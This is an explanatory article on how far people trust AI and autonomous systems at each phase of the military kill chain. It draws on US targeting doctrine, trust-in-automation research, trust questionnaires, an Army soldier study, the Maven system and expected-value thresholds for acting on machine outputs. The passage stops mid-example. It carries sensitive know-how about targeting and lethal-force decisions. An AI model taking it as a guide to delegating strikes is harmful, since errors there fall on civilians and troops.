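# Trust in Autonomous Military Systems Across the Kill Chain, and What Interface Design Can Change

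## What is the kill chain, and what does it mean to trust a machine in it?

A kill chain is the sequence of steps for attacking a target and checking the result. The US armed forces divide it into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). The wording goes back to an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that his service would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) recounts that "engage" and "assess" came later.

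Machines now do part of this work. Some only show an analyst where to look. Others propose a weapon, and a few can choose a target and attack it with no further human decision. People who work with these machines rarely have time to check everything the machines have done, so they must either trust them to some degree or do without them.

### Planned and unplanned attacks

US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which planners do in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets found too late to include in the plan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to targets for about 24 hours of flying, while a dynamic attack may have to go from detection to strike in minutes. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a dynamic attack in Baghdad on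 7 April 2003. Someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a crater at the address.

Time separates the two, not whether the target moves. Planners can schedule an attack on a mobile target, and a bridge on next week's list becomes urgent if enemy troops are about to cross it. Planned targets also go through the six phases, but *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) says the steps mostly confirm decisions planners have already made.

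According to the Air Force, haste means less thought about fuse settings and direction of approach, less coordination with friendly units, and the use of whatever munitions are on the nearest aircraft instead of the best ones. All of these raise the risk of a failed mission or of harm to civilians and friendly troops. A fast machine is therefore most attractive in dynamic targeting, where people also have the least time to check its output.

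### One truck, six phases

Take an invented case: a truck that carries a missile launcher and spends most of its time hidden in a shed.

The find phase starts before the truck appears. Commanders set priorities, and intelligence staff turn them into a plan for which sensors watch which areas. A drone on that plan is filming a road when a long vehicle pulls out. In military doctrine, such a detection is an emerging target, which means it deserves a closer look but nobody yet knows how important it is. Staff may pursue it at once, pass it to the planners of later attacks, keep watching, discard it, or enter it on the no-strike list. Image-recognition software can take over the watching in this phase, going through hours of video and marking the vehicles for an analyst.

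In the fix phase, the staff of the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, point more sensors at the truck. They need a positive identification based on observable characteristics such as the vehicle's shape or electronic emissions, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay exposed. Software can combine the video with radar returns and intercepted signals, compare the result with a library of known vehicles, and put a label and coordinates on a map. The next phase starts from that identification, so a water tanker labelled "launcher" will be treated as a launcher in the rest of the chain unless somebody catches the mistake.

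Tracking means keeping continuous watch on the truck until the attack is over. If the truck drives into a tunnel and the sensors lose it, the staff have to repeat the fix and possibly the find as well. Automation is old here. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes SAGE, the air-defence network that the United States began to use in the late 1950s, whose computers generated aircraft tracks from many radars and showed human operators which defences were within range. (Robert Work is a former US deputy secretary of defense.)

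The target phase includes the decision to attack and is often the longest phase. Operations staff check that the truck meets the commander's criteria and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fight and within what limits. They look for it on the no-strike and restricted target lists, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, match available weapons to the effect they want, and send a recommendation to whoever has the authority to approve it. Software can rank the truck against other targets, pair it with an aircraft and a bomb, or calculate the expected damage.

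To engage, the operations centre sends the order to the crew of the chosen weapon, who must receive it, understand it and confirm that the truck is still a hostile target. Machines have long guided weapons over the last stretch to the target. According to Work, the first mass-produced American weapon to do this dates to May 1943, when an air-dropped torpedo nicknamed Fido began to home in on German submarines by sound. Automation can also time the shot, and in some weapons it picks the target.

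During the assess phase, sensors observe the target location again. Analysts check whether the weapon hit, make a first estimate of the damage, and may recommend a second attack if the weapon plainly missed. A program that compares images from before and after the strike could do some of this.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe find, fix, track and assess as relying heavily on intelligence and surveillance, and target and engage as requiring a lot of labour, forces and decisions. In practice the phases overlap. An armed drone that spots and identifies the truck can complete most of the chain on its own, with a much shorter approval process.

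The level at which a strike is approved depends on the mission and the target. For a planned mission, the commander has already agreed to the target, and the authority to fire normally passes to the crew. For an unplanned one, the Air Force advises commanders to give that authority to the command post with the best picture of the situation and a direct line to the weapon's operators. Strikes on certain sensitive targets need permission from above the joint force commander.

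### Who acts: the machine or the person

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person, who still makes the decision. In the truck example, everything the software did before the approval was decision support. The Gospel and Lavender, which media reports link to Israeli strikes in Gaza, are also decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Both kinds of system could use the same recognition program, but a decision-support system displays the program's label on a screen, while an autonomous weapon system attacks based on it.

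Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether the target is chosen before or after activation. A person using what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon chooses a target or a specific group of targets, then activates the weapon, which may find its own way there. An autonomous weapon selects what to attack after a person activates it. A homing missile that someone fires at the truck in our example is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

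People can be involved in an attack in several ways:

- **Human approval before an attack.** The system completes a task and stops until a person acts. An officer sees the truck, the label and the proposed bomb, and nothing flies until the officer agrees. Specialists describe this as a human in the loop.
- **Human supervision with a veto.** The system can detect, decide and fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. The Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis both have automatic modes of this type, for raids too large for human operators to handle.
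- **No human action after activation.** CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, lay anchored to the sea floor and listened for submarines. On detecting a hostile one it would release a torpedo, with nobody watching.

Work rates CAPTOR's risk of hitting the wrong thing as extremely low, even though it sounds the most alarming of these. There was no civilian traffic at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a weapon for hunting trucks like ours, could fly out as far as 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched its library of signatures. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search grew wider or longer. So how much trust a machine deserves depends on its surroundings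 as well as its design.

The 2012 US directive that Work discusses required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior leaders of novel uses of autonomy. It did not require a person in or on the loop throughout. Even a person with the formal power to approve or veto an attack may have it without necessarily being able to judge the attack well. An officer who has ten seconds to look at a coloured box on a map gives the same formal approval as one who has watched the target all morning, but with much less information.

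### Trust and reliance

Most research on the subject starts from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on trust between people and trust in machines. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because an analyst has no need to trust the software's label if they already know what the truck is or would lose nothing by a mistake.

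Reliance is operator behaviour, either acting on the machine's output or leaving the machine in charge. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and time pressure also affect what people do.

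Trust and reliance therefore don't always go together. Suppose the analyst following the truck distrusts the recognition software because it has failed twice this week. She still relies on its label and passes it on unchanged, because six other vehicles need attention and no second sensor is free. A colleague on the next shift trusts the software, but he identifies the truck by eye because it will be under cover again in twenty seconds and loading the video into the program takes thirty. Lee and See mention this second situation, as well as the case in which switching the automation on is more trouble than it is worth. Counting how often operators accept a machine's advice would give the wrong measure of trust for both analysts.

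Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, which Lee and See treat as the automation's capability. For weapons, a slightly wider definition is more useful, covering the properties that would justify trusting the machine with a given task, because performance is only one of several grounds on which people trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness for the task and conditions at hand. Too much trust, or overtrust, can lead people to use a machine where they should not, while too little, or distrust, can lead them to reject one that would have helped. Lee and See give civilian examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators refused to use automated controllers, which put the benefits of the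 controllers at risk.

Calibrating trust means adjusting it as the system's capability varies. Suppose the software labels launchers correctly 95% of the time on an open desert road but only 60% of the time in a town full of tankers and cranes (the figures are invented). An analyst who trusts the labels equally in both places must be trusting them too much or too little in at least one. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows such differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole. For example, an analyst can sensibly trust the software to follow the truck but doubt its identification of the truck.

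### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave no alert. An analyst who accepts the label "launcher" on a water tanker makes the first error. In the second, a real launcher drives past under camouflage netting, and the analyst doesn't look because the software marked nothing. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better.

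Both terms depend on the quality of the advice. Agreeing with a correct label is not bias, and ignoring a program that is less accurate than the analyst is not aversion. We therefore can't tell much from a high rate of agreement without knowing how often the machine was right. We also can't infer the cause from either error alone, since an overloaded analyst may approve a wrong label that she never believed.

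Researchers disagree about whether deference to the machine or aversion to it is the more likely error in targeting. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume officers will defer, without evidence and without considering aversion. His experiment with two colleagues found no automation bias, though he cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

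### What is in use in 2026

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, is the most prominent fielded example. Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts get through surveillance imagery and video, which is part of the find phase. It has since grown into a platform that fuses data from many sensors to identify objects, assess threats and support decisions, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) that every US combatant command already uses the system and that it presents its output on a digital map.

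Those functions put Maven in the find and fix phases. The Pentagon, as heise online reported in *Palantir*, adds targeting and fire control, and says that humans keep control. The most specific account comes from a less established outlet, International Business Times Australia. It reported in *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* that Maven classifies and ranks potential targets and suggests weapons and the order of strikes, which would take it well into the target phase. It also noted that US Central Command has not detailed the precise role of commercial AI platforms. According to these descriptions, Maven is a decision-support system, and commanders decide whether to strike.

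Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the services to make Maven a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September.

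These measure scale and speed. An operator cannot use them to work out how often Maven identifies a vehicle correctly, which is what calibrated trust depends on. There is little outside evidence on results, and it is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm.

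## Why is trust in a machine not a single quantity?

Even if the Pentagon published Maven's error rate, an analyst could have good reasons to trust its labels more or less than that rate alone would justify. She might know that the software struggles with vehicles parked under trees, or that its developers trained it on pictures from a different sensor. She might have no idea how it arrives at a label. These are beliefs about different things, and new information can change one without changing the others.

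Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that it is not useful to speak of trust in AI-enabled systems as a single thing. People easily slip back into doing so. For example, *Trusted Partners*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls trust complex and multi-dimensional, but then describes it as essentially confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks, both of which concern how well the machine works.

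### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide trust by what the operator believes about the machine's performance, process and purpose. Performance is how well the machine works, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it to do and whether the operator is using it for that.

In the truck example, the analyst could trust the recognition software's performance because it got 19 of its last 20 labels right. She could trust its process because she knows that it compares a vehicle's length and wheel spacing with a library of launchers, and that both are easy to see on an open road. Or she may have heard only that the developers built it to find launchers in desert country, where she is working, and so trust its purpose.

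These grounds fail in different ways. Suppose the enemy starts bolting water tanks onto launchers. The software's record stays at 19 out of 20 until the mistakes accumulate, but an analyst who knows that it relies on a vehicle's outline can expect trouble on the first day. Understanding the process can also help her keep her trust after a failure that has little bearing on the next case. If the software mislabels three vehicles because of a smear on one camera's lens, she has no reason to doubt it on footage from other cameras. Lee and See, citing research on couples, expect trust to be less fragile when it rests on more than a record of reliability. Knowing the software's purpose is weak evidence by itself, because the designers may not have achieved it.

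Researchers have proposed longer lists, such as the seven-part IMPACTS model for human-machine teams, which split some of these grounds more finely.

### Why people trust the same machine differently

Two analysts can watch the same software label the same vehicles and trust it to different degrees. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in a paper also called *Trust in Automation* and sorted the influences on trust into three layers.

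- **Dispositional trust** is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality.
- **Situational trust** depends on the circumstances. Some of these are external, such as workload and risk, and some belong to the person at that moment, such as mood or self-confidence.
- **Learned trust** comes from experience, including what the person had heard about the system beforehand and what they saw it do.

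Hoff and Bashir divide trust by where it came from, while Lee and See divide it by what it is about. The same change can therefore be described in both ways. If another unit warns the analyst that the software confuses tankers with launchers, the warning changes her learned trust, in Hoff and Bashir's terms, and her belief about performance, in Lee and See's.

The distinction between learned, situational and dispositional trust also matters when correcting trust that is too high or too low. Training can change learned trust. A commander can change situational trust, for example by taking two of six vehicles off an overloaded analyst's screen. Dispositional trust is much harder to change, though a unit can choose whom it assigns to the job.

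Anyone measuring trust also has to distinguish between the layers. If a platoon's average trust in a drone rises from 4 to 5 out of 7 during a week of exercises, the soldiers may have learned that the drone is reliable. But the later missions may also have taken place in daylight, on easy ground and without enemy fire, in which case the extra trust could disappear in the first real fight.

### Predicting a machine and understanding its reasons

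Soldiers trust their rifles and each other in different ways. Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish "thin" trust, which depends on predicting behaviour, from "thick" trust, which depends on knowing why someone acts, including their beliefs, values and reasons. A soldier with thin trust in a rifle knows what it will do in familiar conditions, and the only explanation for its behaviour is mechanical. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because battlefield conditions change quickly and training cannot cover them all. A soldier who knows what a comrade cares about can guess what the comrade will do in a situation neither has met.

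In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that thin trust, which rests on predictability, suits many kinds of artifacts but is difficult to place in autonomous weapons. The weapons they have in mind respond to changes in context and plan beyond an immediate goal, so they may do something new even in a familiar setting. Thick trust, which rests on knowing another's beliefs and desires, is also difficult, because such a machine doesn't have human beliefs or desires and soldiers are unlikely to know whatever it has in their place. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for machines of the near future.

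Their doubt applies only to some autonomous weapons. The CAPTOR mine was autonomous, but it made no plans and behaved predictably, so a navy could have thin trust in it. Roff and Danks see significant barriers to thick trust under current training, doctrine and practice, but they suggest three ways to overcome them, which could be combined. A specialised handler could work with the machine, as handlers do with military dogs. The whole unit could train with it from boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or the armed forces could change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands the weapons and their uses.

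These remedies may not produce thick trust. A dog handler learns over months that his dog hesitates on metal stairs and gets excited around livestock. This knowledge is valuable, but it mostly helps him predict the dog's behaviour more precisely, and a software update could make equivalent knowledge about a weapon useless. *Principles into Practice*, which applies the British defence directive JSP 936 to such problems, emphasises transparency, on the grounds that operators who understand how a weapon makes decisions can develop interpersonal trust in it. An explanation such as "wheel spacing matched a known launcher" helps operators understand the machine's process, but it doesn't show how the machine would weigh a launcher against the school bus next to it, which is closer to what a soldier wants to know about a comrade.

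### Whose trust, and trust to do what

The officer who allows a system into an operations centre and the analyst who uses it there need different things. The officer needs what Tate calls assurance, which is enough justified confidence to authorise the system's use in specified contexts. The analyst needs to rely on the system appropriately, which also depends on training, familiarity and the design of the interface. A report on 10,000 test images might satisfy the officer but be of little help to an analyst looking at one truck half hidden by a wall.

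Evidence that persuades one audience may be irrelevant to another. When American Airlines put the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this could reassure passengers but was of no use to regulators.

Tate's definition of trustworthiness also includes the people who use the system. He considers a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things when people employ it correctly, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably do so. He gives the example of AI systems for reading medical images, which improved doctors' detection of cancer in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection rates in clinical practice. So a weapon could pass every technical test and still be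 untrustworthy if the troops who receive it don't dependably employ it correctly.

Trust depends on the task as much as on the person. McFarland's *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* adopts a model by Jacovi and colleagues in which a person trusts a machine to keep a "contract", meaning to do a specific thing in specific circumstances. Guiding a munition from one place to another is one contract, and classifying a possible target as military or civilian and explaining the reasoning clearly is another. An analyst has several contracts with the same software at once, so her trust needs to distinguish between them, a property Lee and See call specificity.

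McFarland also observes that diplomats discussing autonomous weapons talk about control and almost never about trust. In research on organisations, some scholars treat control and trust as substitutes, while others think that they reinforce each other. McFarland suggests that designers should not require operators to trust a system beyond the limits set by legally required control. This partially answers Roff and Danks. If commanders restrict a weapon to a place and a period in which its behaviour is predictable, soldiers can manage with thin trust, but commanders give up some of the adaptability that made the weapon attractive.

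### False alarms and misses

Even performance can vary in more than one way. A detector can raise a false alarm over a harmless vehicle or miss a launcher. Both errors reduce accuracy, but the operator learns something different from each.

After a run of false alarms, an analyst becomes slower to respond to alerts, and she may start ignoring them. After a run of misses, she stops believing that silence means safety. She goes back to searching the video herself, and her other work suffers. Many researchers follow the psychologist Joachim Meyer in calling the response to alerts "compliance" and the willingness to relax when there are none "reliance". (Reliance in the wider sense used earlier includes both.)

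Two invented detectors show why one trust score hides the difference. Each examines the same 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers it flags | 95 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Other vehicles it flags | 45 of 900 | 5 of 900 |
| Vehicles it classifies correctly | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Alerts that are correct | 95 of 140 (68%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
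| Launchers among the vehicles it does not flag | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 45 of 940 (4.8%) |

Both detectors are 95% accurate. An analyst using detector A should check every alert, since almost a third are wrong, but can mostly leave the unflagged vehicles alone. An analyst using detector B can trust an alert much more, but has to keep checking unflagged vehicles because the detector misses nearly half of all launchers. Asked to rate their trust in their detector from 1 to 7, both analysts might reasonably answer 5, even though they need to be vigilant about opposite things. The rating would also fail to reveal a serious mistake, such as an analyst with detector B trusting the alerts to the right degree but also assuming that unflagged vehicles aren't launchers.

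The numbers change again if launchers are rarer. With 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles and the same error rates, only 16% of A's alerts are correct, and half of B's. A's overall accuracy stays at 95% while B's rises to 99%, although B still misses 45 of the 100 launchers. A program that never flagged anything would also score 99%. An analyst who learned to trust a detector during an exercise full of targets could therefore find that her trust no longer matches the detector's performance in a sector with few targets, even though the software hasn't changed.

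A and B might even be the same program. Recognition software commonly scores each vehicle and issues an alert when the score passes a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the software finds more launchers but also gives more false alarms. If they raise it, the reverse happens. Whether a missed launcher or a false alarm is worse depends partly on the phase of the kill chain.

The effects of the two errors overlap more than Meyer's terms suggest. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave volunteers a monitoring task with an automated aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, whereas false alarms appeared to reduce both reliance and compliance. One plausible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. An analyst who checks an alert finds out within seconds that the vehicle is a tanker, but she may never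 learn about a missed launcher because she had no reason to look at it. Trust in the software's silence is therefore hard to calibrate from ordinary experience, so somebody has to check a sample of the vehicles it didn't flag.

### Two questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and questionnaires for this have existed for decades. But Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* reported in 2024 that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems.

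The best-known questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 and built from words that people associated with trust and distrust. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it. The other seven are mostly positive, for example that the system is dependable or has integrity. Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve into one number.

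Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) found that trust and distrust formed two separate factors, but averaging them into one score treats distrust as simply the absence of trust. The score has a more basic problem when the system is a weapon, because one of the distrust statements is that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. A soldier with complete confidence in an armed drone ought to agree strongly with that statement, which would lower her trust score.

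The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which came out of the defence testing community in 2020, is shorter. It has nine statements, also rated from 1 to 7, and gives two scores. Four statements cover understanding, such as whether the respondent knows the system's limitations. Five cover performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently and whether the respondent feels comfortable relying on its information. In Lee and See's terms, TOAST covers performance and much of process but has little on purpose. Separate scores are an improvement because they show when a soldier rates the system's performance highly but their own understanding poorly, which may mean they trust it on reputation. But neither questionnaire has separate questions for alerts and silence, so neither would distinguish detector A from detector B.

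A questionnaire alone cannot establish that trust is calibrated. A trust score of 5.2 out of 7 and an accuracy of 95% have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other does not measure overtrust. Researchers can check whether scores fall when the machine gets worse and whether people rely on it less in the conditions where it fails. Both checks require measuring the machine and its users together. *What Does Trust Mean in the Context of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems?* (Spayne, 2023) likewise calls for an approach that combines psychology and engineering.

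### The US Army's soldier study

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), of the US Army's armaments centre at Picatinny Arsenal, set out in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* to write a trust questionnaire for weapons. They consider existing scales too general for battle. The data behind those scales also come mainly from civilians or from young military personnel with little operational experience. Their own data come from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

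| Event | Soldiers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Soldiers wargamed two assaults, first without robots and then with the armed drones and four-legged robots projected for 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Experienced soldiers handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Soldiers used simulated versions of an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
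| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Units fought each other with simulated munitions over three weeks; 11 members of one platoon trained with and deployed the armed drone |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Soldiers worked with a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software |
| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 soldiers dropped training rounds from drones; 6 trained with the armed four-legged robot |

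At several events the soldiers answered questions before training, after training and after using the equipment, which helps separate what they learned from what they had expected. Researchers also followed units for a month with body cameras and audio recorders. This is much closer to real use than a laboratory task with students.

Realistic conditions made the live-fire event harder to study. The researchers divided the soldiers into three groups that used drones with different levels of success, a promising test of how performance affects trust, but the test ended when all three drones were broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers managed to zero the weapon and finish a round of practice.

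The team consulted experienced soldiers at West Point for the questionnaire, which asked respondents to compare the AI with a "battle buddy". The items covered life-or-death actions, such as staying concealed, not firing on friendly troops, providing covering fire and carrying out kill orders without micromanagement.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of questions people tend to answer similarly. Responses from the force-on-force exercise, the engineering event and the virtual environment produced four factors. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another concerned negligence or danger, and a third concerned how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth puzzled the researchers because it contained positive questions about trust but loaded negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version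 of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

Factor analysis can only group the questions that researchers choose to include, so this result isn't evidence that trust in weapons has four components. If a questionnaire repeatedly compares a robot with a battle buddy, the analysis is quite likely to produce a factor about that comparison. It can't produce a factor about false alarms if no questions cover them. The three events involved 67 soldiers, which is few for this method, and the equipment ranged from an armed drone to planning software. Different soldiers answering different questions could easily produce three factors or six.

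The result shows how hard it is to write questions that measure only trust in a weapon. The paper gives an overview of the programme and doesn't report how much the soldiers trusted each weapon or whether their trust matched its performance.

### The 2025 guidebook

The Army team did this work for the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute launched in 2023. In April 2025 the centre published its *Guidebook for the Development and TEVV of LAWS to Promote Trustworthiness*, by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

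The CaTE guidebook recommends ways to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and it addresses both the trustworthiness of the system and the trust of its operators, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a research note based on the publication record and abstract. A companion note, *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026), adds that the guidebook covers how to discuss trust, trustworthiness, calibrated trust and ethics and how to build them into a system, using emerging practices, metrics and tools. Neither note mentions a preferred questionnaire or a minimum trust score for fielding a weapon.

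CaTE defines calibrated trust as a process that aims at an ideal state in which a person places "an appropriate amount of trust in machine intelligence based on its strengths and weaknesses". Those strengths and weaknesses can call for more trust in one respect and less in another at the same time, although the word "amount" suggests a single quantity. For example, an analyst should believe detector B's alerts but should not assume that nothing is there when it gives none.

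## Why does each phase call for a different level of trust?

The same recognition software can deserve trust in one phase of the kill chain and not in another. If it mistakes a water tanker for a launcher in the find phase, an analyst wastes a few minutes, but if an autonomous weapon acts on that label in the engage phase, the tanker's driver may die. The software is equally accurate in both phases, but in the engage phase a mistake does more harm and people are less likely to catch it in time.

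This section is about how much trust the facts would justify, which is separate from how people respond to recommendations and whether they balk at lethal ones.

### What a mistake costs in each phase

The table traces an urgent attack on the hidden launcher. The tasks and most of the timings come from the U.S. Air Force's targeting doctrine as it stood before May 2026. A revision that month added requirements on mitigating civilian harm, according to the service's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The errors and their consequences follow from the tasks.

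| Phase | What people delegate | Typical error | Who bears it | Can anyone reverse it? | Time to check | When the truth emerges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Watching video and flagging objects | A false alert or a missed launcher | Analysts, who lose time; troops within range of the missed launcher | A false alert, easily; a miss, only if the launcher reappears | Seconds to minutes per alert | False alerts at the next look; misses often never |
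| Fix | Identifying and locating the object | A wrong label or wrong coordinates | People in or near the mislabelled vehicle, if nobody corrects the error | Yes, until the weapon strikes | As long as the vehicle stays in view | When another sensor looks, or after the attack |
| Track | Following the object | Losing it, or switching to a similar vehicle | Staff who must repeat the fix; people in the other vehicle | Yes, if someone notices | Seconds | A loss at once; a switch perhaps only after the attack |
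| Target | Ranking targets, choosing weapons, estimating damage | A wrong priority, an unsuitable weapon or too low an estimate of harm | Civilians, the attacking crew, troops whom a different target threatens | Yes, until the weapon strikes | Minutes in an urgent attack, days in a planned one | After the attack, if someone investigates |
| Engage | Guiding the weapon and sometimes choosing the target | Hitting the wrong object | Civilians or friendly troops | No | Seconds or none | The impact at once; what the object was, hours later or never |
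| Assess | Comparing images and estimating damage | Reporting a miss as a hit, or a hit as a miss | Troops who face a launcher reported destroyed; people near a needless second strike | A report, yes; a second strike, no | Minutes if the target may escape, otherwise hours or more | Hours for visible damage, weeks or months for wider effects |

Most mistakes made before the engage phase can be reversed, but only if someone checks again. Suppose two similar trucks drive into an underpass and the software follows the wrong one out. If the software had lost the truck, the staff would repeat the fix, but the track on the screen is unbroken, so nothing prompts them to do so.

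A false alert in the find phase also does little harm, because somebody will examine the object before anyone attacks it. This holds only if people later in the kill chain do check the object's label.

Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, divides military AI by use instead of by phase. He sees the risks of misplaced trust as lowest in data analysis, higher in autonomous systems, and highest in software that supports commanders' decisions. He also expects these risks to accumulate, since a commander who relies on planning software also relies on the machines and sensor data beneath it. The decision support Mayer has in mind helps to run whole operations, so one bad recommendation could misdirect many units. A single weapon that picks the wrong target also does irreversible harm, but on a smaller scale.

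### When an output is good enough to act on

Doctors face a similar problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how probable the disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to a truck that may not be a launcher.

Let p be the probability that the machine's output is right. Acting on a right output brings a benefit B, and acting on a wrong one brings a cost C, both compared with not acting. The average result of acting is then

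p × B − (1 − p) × C

Not acting counts as zero, so acting is worthwhile when this amount is above zero. That happens when p × (B + C) is greater than C, or

p > C / (B + C)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version of the same formula, 1 / (1 + B/H), where C is replaced by H, the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease.

In the find phase, acting on an alert means taking another look. Suppose that another look gains 10 units if the launcher is real and loses 1 if it isn't. Looking again is worthwhile when the probability that the launcher is real exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so the analyst should follow up the alerts even if nine out of ten are false. In the engage phase, acting means attacking. If destroying a launcher gains 1 unit and hitting something else loses 19, the probability must exceed 19/20, or 95%. These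 values are invented, and the thresholds depend only on the ratio of gain to loss.

If each of the 13,000 targets that a Pentagon official counted in Operation Epic Fury had only just met a 95% threshold, about 650 strikes would have hit the wrong thing. This is a hypothetical calculation, not an estimate of what happened. Anyone who finds that many errors unacceptable is setting C higher than 19. If C is 99, the threshold rises to 99%.

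The threshold can also fall, because B includes the harm the launcher would do if nobody attacked it. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, B might be 19 instead of 1, and the threshold would drop to 50%. Air Force doctrine makes a similar allowance without the formula, letting a commander accept more risk to attack immediately when a target poses a grave enough threat. The commander should also weigh the planned missions that would lose their aircraft to the new target.

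Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the decision-maker cares about harm compared with benefit. Two commanders can therefore see the same label, believe the same p and make different decisions, without either of them trusting the software too much or too little. They disagree about how much weight to give the harm from a wrong strike, and a more accurate display of p wouldn't settle that.

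The formula needs a value of p that is accurate for the current conditions, which is hard to get. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies, Cools and Maathuis (2024) warn that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons in operations, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and they may meet unexpected situations. The formula also assumes that the costs and benefits stay the same whatever p is. That assumption fails in a crowded town, where the software makes more mistakes and each one is likely to kill more people. Staff would therefore need separate values of both p and C for the town and the desert.

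According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, few doctors use the model, partly because its thresholds differ so much from the ones doctors apply. The model is a guide to what people should do, but it describes their actual behavior poorly.

### One detector, two decisions

In an example with invented numbers, a detector examines 1,000 objects, 20 of which are launchers. It detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects.

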